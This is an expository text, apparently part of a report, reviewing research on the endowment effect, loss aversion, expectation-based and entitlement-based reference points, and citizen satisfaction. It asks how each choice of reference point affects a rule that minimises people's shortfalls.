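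Procedure can affect the gap even with real mugs. Plott and Zeiler (2005) reproduced the gap with a procedure like the one from 1990, but according to The Behavioral Scientist's *endowment effect*, they found none after modifying it. Trading experience seems to matter too. Chapman and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Tong, John List and others in which people with trading experience asked less to sell consumer goods than other people did, but offered about the same to buy them.

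The result for traders has two possible explanations. Practice may teach people what a thing is worth to them, in which case the higher price owners ask is a beginner's error. Traders may also think of goods as stock. Kahneman and colleagues expect loss aversion mainly in people who bought a thing to use rather than to resell. If they are right, a dealer's indifference to parting with a mug is weak evidence of how a tenant feels about losing her flat.

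### Loss aversion, bad deals and uncertainty

If loss aversion causes the gap between selling and buying prices, people who are more averse to losses should show a larger gap. Chapman and colleagues tested this in nationally representative surveys of 4,000 US adults. Each participant named both a selling price and a buying price for the same lottery tickets, one of which gave an even chance of 10,000 points (about $10) or nothing. Using lottery tickets let the researchers measure the gap and loss aversion in the same currency. If they had used mugs, a weak correlation would have proved little, because people may feel differently about losing mugs and losing money.

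On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it. As is usual, the selling price was higher for 58% of them, while 12% named equal prices and 30% offered more than they asked for.

The surveys also measured loss aversion in three ways, for instance by asking how much someone would risk losing for an even chance of winning 5,000 points. People with more loss aversion did not show a reliably larger gap between selling price (WTA) and buying price (WTP) on any of the three measures. The correlation between WTA and WTP was about −0.1, so a person's selling price barely predicts their buying price. People who named a high selling price for one ticket tended to do so for the other as well, so careless answers don't explain the weak correlation.

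The evidence is mixed. An earlier study of Brown University students found that the more loss-averse students had larger gaps, and Chapman and colleagues saw hints of the same among the top scorers on the intelligence test in their study. A German study that used a physical object also found a link, while another in a representative German sample found none. Chapman and colleagues released their results as a working paper, without peer review, but their study is a large test of the standard explanation in the setting where it should work best.

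A rival explanation is that buyers and sellers are both trying to avoid a bad deal. Suppose a mug is worth $2 to Ana, and shops charge $5 for it. She would pay no more than $2 to buy it, but if she owned it she would ask for $5, because selling for less would feel like being cheated. The $3 gap then comes from the shop price, not from loss aversion.

Weaver and Frederick tested this by changing the price tag on a box of candy. With a tag of $1.49, sellers wanted $1.58 on average and buyers offered $1.20. With a tag of $4.00, sellers wanted $2.88 and buyers offered $1.54. *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues, 2020) describes that experiment and also reviews 13 studies in which participants had seen a store price. In all of them, selling prices were closer to the store price than buying prices were.

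This pattern alone doesn't rule out loss aversion, because if people think shops overcharge, any increase in owners' prices brings those prices closer to the store price. Achtypi and colleagues therefore asked people what they believed about the market. In one experiment, owners of a university water bottle wanted a median of £4 and buyers offered £1, yet both groups gave similar estimates of what water bottles cost. In another, owning the product didn't change people's opinion of its quality or of the right price for that quality. Sellers asked for roughly that price, and buyers offered much less.

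People may also be unsure what a thing is worth to them. Chapman and colleagues discuss a theory in which someone thinks an object could be worth anything from $2 to $5. When selling, she asks for $5 in case it is worth that much, and when buying, she offers $2 in case it is worth no more. The low end of a person's range may be only weakly related to the high end, which would explain why WTA and WTP are almost unrelated.

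### Two questions about one appointment

The wording of a survey can introduce the status quo into a rule that is supposed to use another reference point. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally entitled to a weekly physiotherapy appointment, but the clinic has only one, and Ana has it now. Whoever goes without it falls short by its value, which is $5 a week for each of them, so the minimax rule favors neither.

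The system has no record of these values, so it relies on a survey. Ana has the appointment, so her question is "What would compensate you for losing this?", while Ben's is "What would you give to gain it?" If both have a λ of 1.5, Ana answers $7.50 and Ben $3.33. The system then records a larger shortfall for Ana if she loses the appointment than for Ben if he never gets it, so she keeps it. Ben's answer exceeds hers only if the appointment is worth more than λ² × 5, or $11.25, to him. Although the designer chose entitlements as the reference point, the survey favours whoever already has the appointment.

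Kahneman and colleagues describe a similar result from a survey of electricity customers in California. One group had much more reliable service than the other. Both ranked six combinations of reliability and price, and knew that their answers would help to set company policy. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% ranked their current arrangement first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's service at a 30% discount. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% ranked their own arrangement first, and 5.8% wanted the better service for 30% more. A company that followed both groups' answers would have left the unequal service in place. Kahneman and colleagues admit that some of the customers with frequent power cuts may simply have learned to cope with them.

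If everyone had the same λ, a designer could correct for the wording by dividing Ana's answer by 1.5 and multiplying Ben's by 1.5, which gives $5 for both. But the correction doesn't work if WTA and WTP are as weakly related as Chapman and colleagues found. For the 30% of people who would pay more than they would accept, it goes in the wrong direction.

The minimax rule is especially sensitive to this because it responds to the most extreme answer. In the lottery surveys, the median person's selling price was 1.18 times their buying price, but the average ratio was 2.07 because some people had very large gaps. A minimax system that asks holders for their selling prices is therefore likely to base its decision on the answer of one of these people.

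A better method is to ask everyone the choosers' question: "Would you rather have the appointment or this amount of money?" Ana and Ben would then both be comparing two gains. Ana would have to imagine that she doesn't have the appointment yet. This may be hard, because the mug owners were also just choosing between a mug and money, and they still answered differently from the choosers.

A shared question doesn't remove differences in wealth. Ben can't offer money he doesn't have, while nothing limits what Ana can ask for. This makes little difference for a mug, but a lot for housing or medical care. Part of the gap between their answers may therefore exist only because Ben is poor, and treating it as evidence that his shortfall is smaller would penalise him for his poverty.

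### Whether to count the extra

If the appointment is worth $5 to Ana and she asks for $7.50, the designer has to decide whether to count the extra $2.50 in her shortfall. The argument for counting it is that losing something hurts, and that pain affects how well a person fares. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment in which half of a class of 63 students received pens. Later, 56% of the owners preferred a pen to two chocolate bars, compared with 24% of the other students. But the owners didn't rate pens as more attractive. Kahneman and colleagues infer that owning something mainly adds "the pain of giving it up". If so, Ana would feel a pain at losing the appointment that Ben wouldn't feel at never getting it, and the extra $2.50 belongs in her shortfall.

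As with the disruption from abandoned plans, the system should count this pain only once. Ana's $7.50 already includes it, so multiplying that figure by a λ of 1.5 would count the pain twice and record $11.25 for an appointment worth $5. The system should also account for how long the pain lasts. If Ana is upset for a week but would have kept the appointment for a year, the extra $2.50 applies to one week out of 52. Someone asked in advance may not know how quickly she would get over the loss.

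The opposite view is that the extra amount comes from how people answer questions about prices, and that the loss itself would cost Ana no more than $5. This is plausible if people have misunderstood the procedure or are bargaining out of habit, and even more plausible if they know that a high answer will help them keep what they have. The mug experiments could remove that motive by drawing a price at random, but a system that uses people's answers to allocate appointments creates it.

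If owners ask high prices to avoid a bad deal, the size of their loss depends on whether they could have sold the item. When Ana loses a mug that she values at $2 but could have sold for $5, she is $5 worse off. If nobody would have bought it, she has lost only $2. She can't sell a clinic appointment, so the price that private clinics charge shouldn't raise her shortfall. An offer below that price may still make her feel cheated, but she would be reacting to the offer, and might feel differently if the clinic reassigned the appointment by lottery.

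This explanation doesn't make buyers' answers reliable either. In the experiments by Achtypi and colleagues, buyers named prices far below what they thought the product should cost. Some may not have wanted a water bottle, but a buyer who hopes for a bargain also offers less than the thing is worth to him. If a designer replaces Ana's WTA with a WTP to remove her advantage, the system may understate everyone's losses.

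If the gap comes from uncertainty, the two answers give a range for the person's loss, not its exact size. When someone asks for $5 to give something up but offers only $2 to get it, the system could record both figures and check whether its decision changes between them. If the decision does change, a trial period might help. Ana could go without the appointment for a month while Ben uses it, and both could then answer again with a better idea of how much it helps them.

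These causes can operate together, but a survey designer can partly separate them by changing the survey. If answers rise when people see a higher market price, as they did with the candy, part of the gap comes from the price. If practice rounds shrink the gap, part of it was probably confusion. Asking people again some months after a real loss would show whether the pain lasted. The gap that remains after these checks is the part most likely to reflect real harm from losing something, but it may not depend on ownership alone, since in some experiments people's reactions depend on what they expected to keep.

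## Expectations as the reference point

The mug owners expected to take their mugs home, so it is hard to tell whether they were attached to what they had or to what they expected to keep. Outside the laboratory, what people have often differs from what they expect to have, for instance when a contract is about to end or a promotion looks certain. A designer can then set r at what each stakeholder expects to have instead of what the records show they have now.

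### Predictions and beliefs about what is right

A review of consumer research found 56 definitions of "expectation" (cited in Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023, *Experimental evidence on the determinants of citizens’ expectations toward public services*). The main distinction is between predictive and normative expectations. For example, someone may predict that a new identity card will take six weeks but believe it should take two.

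This difference can change the decision. Suppose Ben predicts 30 but believes he ought to have 60, while Ana and Chi think they ought to get what they predict. The rule chooses Q if it measures from predictions and S if it measures from normative expectations. Ben caused the same switch earlier by falsely claiming to expect 60, but here he is answering honestly.

A survey that asks Ben what he expects could get either number. *Interpreting expectations*, an experiment with citizens, found that people understand such questions very differently, and that asking several of them together only increased the differences. A designer should at least ask "What do you think will happen?" or "What do you think ought to happen?", and check that people know which one they are answering.

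### Recent beliefs as the reference point

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), Kőszegi and Rabin set out the best-known theory of where reference points come from. They combine gain-loss utility with the assumption that the reference point r is what a person recently believed would happen, where "recently" means between when she first thought about the decision and shortly before the outcome. They call this an "extreme assumption" and defend it mainly on the grounds that it fits everyday examples and reconciles earlier findings.

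An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will probably feel a loss, even if the new salary is much higher than her old one. Similarly, a person who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go. The status quo can't explain this difference, because neither of them lost something they already had.

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that most of the evidence for the status quo as the reference point supports their theory equally well, because people in those experiments expected to keep what they had. Their theory also explains why traders show little or no endowment effect. A merchant expects to sell her stock, so parting with it doesn't feel like a loss, but failing to sell it feels like losing money. Buyers' offers also depend on their expectations. A shopper who thought she would probably buy a pair of shoes will pay more for them, because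 going home without them now feels like a loss. If she expected a low price, she will pay less, because paying more than she expected feels like a loss.

People are often unsure what will happen, so in the theory they compare the outcome with each possibility they had anticipated, weighted by its probability. Someone who faced an even chance of $0 or $100 and gets $50 feels a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100. If gains and losses have weight η = 1 and losses count λ = 2.5 times as much as gains, her utility is 50 + 25 − 62.5 = 12.5. If she had been certain of getting $50, her utility would be 50.

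The same method can increase a shortfall. If Chi's expectation of 80 is the average of an even chance of 60 or 100, an outcome of 70 is 10 below that average. Compared with each possibility separately, it has a shortfall of 30 against 100 and none against 60, for an average of 15. An earlier theory by Bell (1985) uses the average expectation instead, so a designer has to choose between the two.

The date at which an expectation is measured matters as much as the date chosen for the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who learns, five minutes beforehand, that she won't receive $100 she has long expected. She changes her prediction at once but still feels the loss. A system that asked for her expectation after giving her the news would record no shortfall.

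Finally, the theory assumes that people predict correctly, including their own choices. In a group decision, this means that if the system announces option R long in advance and everyone believes it, Ana expects 60, Ben 55 and Chi 50, and nobody has a shortfall. The same is true of P, Q and S. Kőszegi and Rabin reach a similar result for one person: when nothing is uncertain, she chooses as if only the outcomes mattered. Measuring shortfall against such expectations therefore penalises surprises but doesn't help to choose between options that everyone can foresee. To choose between those options, the designer has to use beliefs from before the announcement.

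### Experiments on work and exchange

If expectations set the reference point, changing what people expect should change how hard they work, even if the pay for extra work stays the same. *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Falk and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 180 students at the University of Bonn. The students counted zeros in tables of 150 digits, at 20 cents per correct table, and could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes. One contained a card saying the student would receive what they had earned by counting, and the other a card saying they would receive a fixed sum instead. The students opened their envelopes only after they stopped working.

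The fixed sum was 3 euros for one group and 7 euros for the other. In both groups, an extra table adds 10 cents to a student's average pay. But a student in the 7-euro group who has earned 4 euros will feel a loss if the card pays out her earnings, and counting more tables makes that loss smaller. Once she has earned more than 7 euros, each further table adds to the loss she would feel if the card paid the fixed sum. With η at 1 and λ at 2.5, an extra table is worth 17.5 cents to her when her earnings are below the fixed sum, but only 2.5 cents when they are above it.

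On average, the students stopped at 7.37 euros when the fixed sum was 3 euros and at 9.22 euros when it was 7. In the first group, 15% stopped at exactly 3 euros, compared with 1.7% in the second. The shares who stopped at exactly 7 euros were 3.3% and 16.7%. In a third group, the 3 euros were a possible bonus on top of the earnings, so working longer couldn't reduce the loss from missing the bonus. Only 3.3% of this group stopped at 3 euros, although the instructions mentioned the figure just as often, so seeing the number doesn't by itself explain why students in the first group stopped there.

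Ericson and Fuster (2011) found a similar effect in an exchange experiment, where people who thought they would probably keep a mug were less willing to swap it for a pen. But later experiments of both kinds found weaker or opposite effects.

In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026), Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues suggest a reason. The earlier tests assumed that everyone is loss-averse, but some people are gain-seeking, meaning that gains count more for them than losses (λ below 1). Gain-seeking people should react to a change in expectations in the opposite way from loss-averse people, so the average effect can be close to zero even if everyone behaves as the theory predicts. Campos-Mercade and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 1,524 people in total, that first measured each person's attitude to gains and losses and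 then changed what people expected.

In one experiment, 500 people in San Diego chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe at each of 30 rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a row, and others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 30 or 10 cents. Loss-averse people should choose fewer rows when the rate is uncertain, and gain-seeking people should choose more. With η at 1, an extra row at the 30-or-10-cent rate is worth 12.5 cents to someone with a λ of 2.5, and 22.5 cents to someone with a λ of 0.5.

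They then chose how much to work under two more sets of terms. Both gave a 50% chance of being paid 20 cents a row, and otherwise paid either $20 or nothing, however much the person had done. The chance of $20 was 5% under the "low" terms and 45% under the "high" terms. Under the high terms, people who receive only their transcribing earnings are likely to feel they have missed out on $20, and they can reduce this loss by working more.

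Among the 453 people with usable answers, 71% were loss-averse and 29% gain-seeking, although for half of them the estimate was too imprecise to be sure which they were. People offered about 26% more work under the high terms. The increase tended to be larger for people with a higher λ, but the correlation was only 0.18.

The other experiment, with 1,024 people in Bonn, used objects such as a thermos and a picnic mat. Each person received one of two objects, then said how much they liked and wanted each and which they would rather keep. Those who were unusually keen on the object they had received counted as more loss-averse. By this measure, 76% were loss-averse and 24% gain-seeking.

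The participants then received one of two different objects and could keep or swap it. Some sessions added a 50% chance that the experimenters would swap the object even if the participant chose to keep it. In those sessions, a person who tries to keep her object can't be sure which one she will end up with, and will feel some loss either way. Loss-averse people can avoid this by agreeing to swap.

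On average, the chance of a forced swap made no difference, and the share of people who agreed to swap was 38% both with and without it. But people reacted in opposite ways depending on their λ. According to the line the researchers fitted to the results, the chance of a forced swap made people with a λ of 2.5 about 21 percentage points more likely to swap, and people with a λ of 0.5 about 23 points less likely.

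Campos-Mercade and colleagues also report where the theory failed. In the transcription experiment, gain-seeking people should have worked less under the high terms, but on average they worked slightly more. Both groups responded less to the change in terms than the theory predicts. In the exchange experiment, the reaction changed direction at a λ of about 1.5 rather than the predicted 1, so some mildly loss-averse people behaved like gain-seekers. They suspect that measurement errors explain part of this, and that the status quo, attention, anchoring and limits on reasoning also affect the reference point.

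These results are good evidence that expectations matter, but they don't help a designer much in predicting how an individual will react. Expectations and loss aversion together explained only about 2% of the variation in who swapped. In the San Diego experiment, loss aversion measured with lotteries had a correlation of only 0.09 with loss aversion measured with work, and it didn't predict how people reacted to the change in terms. A system therefore can't estimate how much a broken expectation will hurt someone by measuring their λ with a few bets.

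The gain-seeking minority is also a problem for any rule that counts only shortfalls. With η at 1 and λ at 0.5, the weight on shortfalls in the gain-loss formula for a group falls to −0.25, so a gain-seeking person would rather risk a shortfall for the chance of an equally large surplus. A designer can still protect such people from shortfalls, but needs a reason other than their attitude to losses.

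### Satisfaction ratings

Kőszegi and Rabin's theory implies that, if the outcome stays the same, a person with a lower reference point is happier. Research on satisfaction with public services starts from a similar idea, the expectancy-disconfirmation model. "Disconfirmation" is the gap between how good a service seems and how good people expected it to be. In a simple version,

rating = a × performance + b × expectation + c × (performance − expectation).

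The term with c is the comparison itself. The term with b allows for people who expect a good service and therefore judge it more kindly, whatever it is like. Rearranging gives

rating = (a + c) × performance + (b − c) × expectation.

Lowering expectations therefore raises the rating only if c is larger than b.

Van Ryzin (2013) tested the model with an imaginary town. Participants read a press release that either warned of dirtier streets after budget cuts or promised that the streets would stay as clean as before. They then saw a photograph of a street that was either almost clean or slightly littered, and rated their satisfaction with the town government. Expectations averaged 3.75 on a seven-point scale among those who read the warning and 4.61 among those who read the promise. The photograph affected satisfaction, but the press release had no clear effect on it.

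*Reconsidering the expectancy disconfirmation model* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu, 2017) reports three repeats of the experiment with online participants. The first version stayed close to the original. The second used stronger statements and more extreme photographs, in case Van Ryzin's had been too subtle. In the third, participants saw the photograph first and then read the statement, which the town had supposedly issued two months earlier. The table shows roughly what share of the variation in ratings each factor explained, after setting aside the variation explained by the other factors.

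| Version | Participants | Photograph | Statement about expectations | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy | 309 | 11.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Extreme materials | 173 | 68.2% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Photograph first | 165 | 16.6% | 14.9% | 2.7% |

In all three versions, people who read the more optimistic statement were more satisfied, which is the opposite of what a simple comparison with expectations predicts. The difference was small in the close replication, where people rated the cleaner street 4.92 out of 7 after the optimistic statement and 4.57 after the pessimistic one. When people saw the photograph before the statement, they rated the same street 5.71 and 3.83. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu think people used the statement as an anchor to reinterpret what they had already seen, but they admit the order of the questions may explain part of the effect.

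They conclude that people don't make the comparison central to the model, because the effect of the photograph didn't depend on the statement in the way they predicted. This conclusion is too strong. In the simple formula above, performance and expectation have separate effects that add up, so there would be no interaction even if people did compare the two. The experiments do suggest that b is at least as large as c, so that any pleasure at a better street than expected is outweighed by the tendency to judge in line with expectations. They are also little guide to serious disappointments, since no participant lived in the town or had made plans that depended on it.

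Filtenborg, Gaardboe and Sigsgaard-Rasmussen (2017), in *Experimental replication*, gave 1,425 Danes either low or high expectations. According to Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu, this study used schools and libraries instead of streets, reproduced Van Ryzin's findings and found that expectations also directly affected satisfaction. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A replication of “an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory of citizen satisfaction”*, repeated the experiment in Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Their results supported Van Ryzin's, and they consider the model promising. An online record of replications, FORRT's *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*, lists the Chinese study as successful and the one by Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu as mixed. But reproducing Van Ryzin's results doesn't necessarily confirm the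 model, because his regression analysis supported it while his comparison of randomly assigned groups didn't.

*The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 17 studies and found support for the model overall, though the results depended on the studies' design. One design choice is how to measure the gap between expectations and performance. In Van Ryzin's *Testing the expectancy disconfirmation model of citizen satisfaction with local government* (2006), subtracting people's expectations from their performance ratings produced results that fit the model, but asking them directly how the service compared with their expectations didn't. Part of the support may come from the subtraction itself, because a gap calculated this way rises with the performance rating and so tends to correlate with satisfaction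 even if expectations have no effect.

The same change can therefore affect a computed shortfall and a satisfaction rating differently. If Chi gets 70 and her expectation falls from 80 to 70, her computed shortfall drops from 10 to zero, but her satisfaction rating may rise, stay the same or fall. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu advise public managers who want better ratings against lowering expectations, and suggest that raising them may work better. This advice doesn't apply to a system that minimises the computed shortfall, because lowering an expectation that exceeds the outcome always reduces that shortfall.

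### How easily expectations change

People's predictions change when they get new information. In *Managing Citizens' Expectations of Public Service Performance*, James (2011) reports a field experiment that gave people information about local services. Information about excellent performance raised their predictions, and information about poor performance lowered them by more. Their beliefs about how good the service should be didn't change. James infers that poor services will leave people dissatisfied, rather than lead them to accept less.

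This makes normative expectations look like a more stable reference point, but Bellé and colleagues describe some evidence against this. In an experiment by Favero and Kim (2021), information about past performance and about other places changed both kinds of expectation. In a study by Hjortskov (2021), normative expectations were higher among agreeable, conscientious and open people, and lower among extraverts. Two people in the same situation could therefore have different shortfalls because of their personalities.

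In experiments on predictions, Bellé and colleagues told 2,438 Italians that the wait for an electronic identity card in their municipality was either much longer or much shorter than a benchmark. The benchmark was either the wait in most other places or the wait most citizens thought right. With both benchmarks, people told that the wait was longer expected to wait about four days more than people told it was shorter.

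Even a meaningless number may affect expectations. In another experiment, 538 people looked at a blank screen, the number 50 or the number 500 for ten seconds, and then estimated how many days an imaginary town would take to process an application. The average answers were 11, 16 and 50 days respectively. The last average was so high because some people answered 500. If the rest of that group expected about 16 days, like those who saw the number 50, about ten people out of 148 could account for the whole difference. They may have taken the number as a hint or just copied it, but either way, a few such people could determine which option a minimax rule selects.

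The identity-card experiment also gives some evidence that lower expectations go with higher satisfaction. The researchers told participants that the actual wait would be 27 or 55 days and asked how satisfied they were, on a scale from 0 to 10. For each extra day people had expected to wait, their rating was 0.06 points higher. But the message didn't cause most of the differences in what people expected, and patient people may both predict longer waits and mind them less. Even if the whole relationship were causal, the four days that the message added to the expected wait would raise the rating by only about 0.24 points, compared with 1.17 points for shortening the actual wait from 55 to 27 days.

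When Bellé and colleagues repeated the experiment, they first asked people how long a wait was acceptable. Their answers were more closely related to satisfaction than the predicted wait was. The gap between the predicted and actual wait still mattered, but people seem to judge a service partly by what they think is right.

### Disappointment and plans

The best reason to use expectations is that people plan around them. Suppose Chi, whose income is 50, expects it to rise to 80 because her employer is about to expand, and signs a lease on a larger flat. If her income rises to only 60, she is better off than before but may be unable to pay the rent. Her shortfall is 20 when measured from her expectations, but zero when measured from the status quo. By contrast, if Ana has known for a year that her contract will end, she has had time to prepare for a lower income, and measuring from her present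 income of 80 would exaggerate the disruption.

The reliance argument for the status quo therefore seems to support predictions as the reference point better than it supports the status quo, since what people have now matters to their plans mainly because they expect to keep it. The argument also faces the same objections about insurance and double counting. If someone made Chi a promise, she may also have an entitlement, which doesn't depend on whether she believed the promise.

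Disappointment is also unpleasant in itself, even for someone who has made no plans. It belongs in the decision for the same reason as the pain of giving up a possession, and in both cases it matters how long the feeling lasts. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite evidence that reference points adapt quickly in experiments. If people adapt as quickly outside the laboratory, a rule based only on their initial disappointment will give too much weight to bad surprises.

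### Low hopes and exaggerated claims

Someone who expects little can be very badly off without having a shortfall, as Ben is under Q. If the other expectations stayed the same, he would have to expect more than 55 for the rule to select an option that helped him. No option gives him more than 55, so no realistic expectation would be high enough.

Chi benefits from the opposite effect. If she expected 60 instead of 80, the largest shortfall would be 5 under P and 10 under Q, so the rule would choose P and give her 60 instead of 70. Her optimism gains her 10 points, even if she has no better claim than Ben.

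This is especially unfair if Ben's expectations are low because others have treated him badly. In an observational part of his study, James found that people predicted better services where past performance had been better. If the council has neglected Ben's street for years, he may have learned to expect a dirty street, and the council can then leave it dirty without recording a shortfall. He may also have stopped wanting a cleaner one, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Using his normative expectation would help only if he still believes he deserves better.

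People can also lie about what they expect. Suppose Ana says she expects 100 when she really expects 85. Her claimed shortfall becomes 20 under P and 25 under Q, while Chi's stays at 20 under P and 10 under Q. The largest shortfall is now 20 under P and 25 under Q, so the rule switches to P. Ana gets 80 instead of 75, and Chi gets 60 instead of 70. Any claim above 95 would have had the same effect.

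Others can respond by making the same claim. If Chi also claims to expect 100, the rule chooses Q again. If Ben then does the same, all three have the same reference point, so the rule becomes maximin and chooses R. Ana ends up with 60, less than she would have had if everyone had been honest. The answers then contain no information about what anyone expects, and anyone who still answers honestly is at a disadvantage.

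The designer could limit each claim to the best outcome the person could get under any option. Ana could then claim no more than 80, and Chi no more than 70. But if everyone claims the maximum, expectations again have no influence. The rule becomes minimax regret, which selects S in this example.

Adding up the shortfalls works better against exaggeration here. Ana already expects more than any option would give her, so raising her claim by 15 adds 15 to the total under every option and leaves the choice at Q. The same is true of Chi, and Ben couldn't change the choice by claiming more either. But this means Ben stays at 30 even if he honestly starts to expect more.

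Another possibility is to ignore people's stated expectations and use pay scales, waiting times and official announcements to estimate what a well-informed person in their position would have predicted. This makes lying harder and protects people who relied on good information. It doesn't help Ben, because a well-informed person in his position might also predict 30.

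## Entitlements as the reference point

Ben may expect only 30 because he has never heard of a disability benefit he has a right to. Measuring his shortfall from entitlements would still count the missing benefit, and it doesn't protect stolen goods as measuring from present holdings does. But the designer has to find out who is entitled to what, and decide what to do when there isn't enough for everyone.

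A claim is valid if someone else has a duty to provide or respect the thing claimed. The duty can come from a law, a promise or a contract. People who helped to produce something, such as partners in a business, may have a claim based on their contribution. Members of a group may have equal claims simply because they have equal standing, just as each citizen has one vote. The 60 points due to Ana, Ben and Chi could be a claim of this last kind.

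These sources can conflict. Suppose Chi also has a contract that guarantees her 70. The largest shortfall is then 30 under P and Q, 20 under R and 15 under S, so the rule selects S instead of R. Chi gets 55 instead of 50, and Ben gets 45 instead of 55. Whether Chi's contract should leave Ben with 10 fewer points depends on which kind of claim takes priority, and the rule can't determine that.

Economists often use "entitlement" for a feeling. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) adopt Ekkehart Schlicht's definition of entitlements as "rights, as perceived by the individual", together with a readiness to defend them. In that sense, Ana is entitled to 80 if she is sufficiently convinced that she is, but her conviction alone doesn't oblige anyone to provide that amount.

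### Legitimate expectations

Some expectations are also entitlements. If a tax office announces a refund for anyone who insulates their home this year, people who do so expect the refund and have a claim to it. Lawyers and philosophers call this a legitimate expectation. Unlike the normative expectations that surveys measure, it requires more than a belief about what ought to happen.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls based legitimate expectations on the public rules of just institutions. People who do what the rules encourage acquire a claim to what the rules offer, regardless of their moral worth.

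Alexander Brown, a political theorist, pays more attention to who caused the expectation. His *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations for Public Administration* (2017) starts from the fact that even well-run democracies create expectations that they later can't fulfil, for example because money runs out. As UEA Politics' *Legitimate expectations* summarises his view, an expectation's legitimacy depends on whether the agency was responsible for creating it. Brown would still let agencies frustrate such expectations for the public good if they pay adequate compensation. He thinks this builds trust and makes official commitments credible.

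The two accounts can lead to different conclusions when an official encourages a hope without the right to do so. Suppose a housing officer assures Chi that a vacant council flat is hers, although Ben, who is first on the waiting list, is legally entitled to it. Chi then gives up her lease. On Rawls's account, she seems to have no claim to the flat, because she was never entitled to it under the rules. On Brown's, she may well have a legitimate expectation, because the agency's officer caused it. Both accounts allow the agency to give Ben the flat, but Brown's gives Chi a stronger case for compensation.

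The amount depends on where Chi's loss is measured from. Say she had 50 points before the officer's assurance, would have 80 in the flat and has 45 now that she has lost her lease. She is 35 points below what the officer told her to expect, but only 5 below where she would be if he had said nothing. Contract lawyers call these the expectation measure and the reliance measure. According to UEA's *Should governmental administrative agencies be forced by the courts*, Brown holds agencies liable for losses they directly cause by creating an expectation and then frustrating it. Chi's loss on that account could be either amount.

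The reliance measure seems better here. Suppose Ben would fall 30 points short without the flat. If r is 80 for Chi, the minimax rule gives the flat to Chi, and Ben is denied his legal right because of an official's mistake. If r is 50, Ben gets the flat and the agency owes Chi 5 points.

Causing an expectation is also not enough to make it legitimate. A council that assures residents it will keep a minority out of their neighbourhood owes them nothing when it stops doing so. Rawls excludes this case by requiring that the institutions be just.

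In *Do we need a theory of legitimate expectations*, Tomlinson sees no pressing need for more theory in this area of law and prefers to recognise that several values are at stake. A judge can weigh those values case by case, but a system that computes shortfalls needs a number for r, so its designer must either fix the weights in advance or leave the hard cases to a person.

### Fair prices and wages

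People judge even ordinary business decisions by what they think each side is due. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone to judge hypothetical business decisions. 82% of respondents said it would be unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm.

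| Decision | Share who called it unfair |
|---|---|
| A shop cuts an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because other shops now hire at $7 | 83% |
| The employee leaves, and the shop pays a replacement $7 | 27% |
| A profitable company cuts wages by 5% because it could easily find cheaper workers | 77% |
| A company that is losing money cuts wages by 5% | 32% |
| A landlord whose costs have gone up raises the rent, which forces out a tenant on a fixed income | 25% |
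| A landlord raises the rent because the tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to leave | 91% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain the answers with a principle of "dual entitlement". Customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms of a relevant earlier transaction, and the firm to its usual profit. The firm may worsen those terms to protect its profit, but not to increase it. The current employee therefore has a claim to $9, but her replacement does not.

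When a firm's costs rise, someone must lose part of an entitlement, and most respondents let the firm pass on the whole increase. For example, 79% accepted a grocer's decision to charge 30 cents more for lettuce that cost him 30 cents more. The answers about the tenant on a fixed income suggest that these judgments have little to do with who can best afford the loss. A system that learned its reference points from these judgments would protect the landlord's profit before the tenant's home.

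Kahneman and colleagues write that people judge by the earlier transaction because it is normal, "not necessarily because it is just", so they don't claim that the public is right. They add that terms which once seemed unfair can become accepted, which means felt entitlements can drift towards whatever people already have. Felt entitlements also depend on wording. With no inflation, 62% objected to a 7% pay cut, but with 12% inflation, only 22% objected to a 5% raise, although workers lose about the same purchasing power in both cases.

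### Contracts and aggrievement

Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, give a formula for the resentment that people feel when they get less than they think they are due:

aggrievement = best payoff the contract allows − payoff received.

In Hart and Moore's model, aggrievement is a shortfall with the reference point r set at the best outcome the contract allows. They assume that aggrieved people respond by "shading", or withholding goodwill that no court can enforce. For instance, a wedding caterer might use cheaper ingredients in the cake.

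Suppose a buyer values a machine part at 100, and supplying it costs the seller nothing. If they leave the price open, the buyer feels entitled to pay 0 and the seller feels entitled to receive 100. At a price of p, the buyer is aggrieved by p and the seller by 100 − p, so their total aggrievement is

p + (100 − p) = 100

at any price. If each point of aggrievement leads to shading that costs the other side θ (theta) points, they lose 100θ in total. With θ at 0.2, that is 20 points. Limiting the price to between 40 and 60 in advance reduces the total aggrievement to 20 and the loss to 4, and a fixed price removes both. A fixed price can prevent trade if costs change, however. Hart and Moore also think that it will only be accepted without resentment if the parties agreed on it under fairly competitive conditions.

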